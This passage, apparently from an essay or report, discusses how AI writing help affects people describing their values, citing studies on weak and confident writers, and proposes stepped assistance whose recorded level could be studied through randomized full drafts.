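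The people who most need help with writing are also the most exposed to its effects. In Röttger's study, the model changed readers' impressions most where the person's own writing was weakest. Confident writers can lose patience with help they don't need. Suggestions that "almost never were taking my writing where I wanted to go" angered one trained writer in the study by Bhat and colleagues. For others, a chatbot's help makes it possible to take part. A student who spoke English as a second language told Zhang and colleagues that the bot hadn't got confused, as human listeners might.

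One compromise is to increase the help in steps. The father starts with a blank page. If he gets stuck, the project gives him an open question, then a request for an example, then a list with gaps, and only then a full draft. It records how much help he received, so that anyone who uses his card can tell how much of it to attribute to him.

The record alone would not show what effect the help had. If curiosity appears mostly on the cards of people who needed a full draft, the model may have put it there, or people who care about curiosity may have more trouble describing what they value than people who care about rules do. To find out, researchers would have to give full drafts to randomly chosen people, whether or not they had got stuck.
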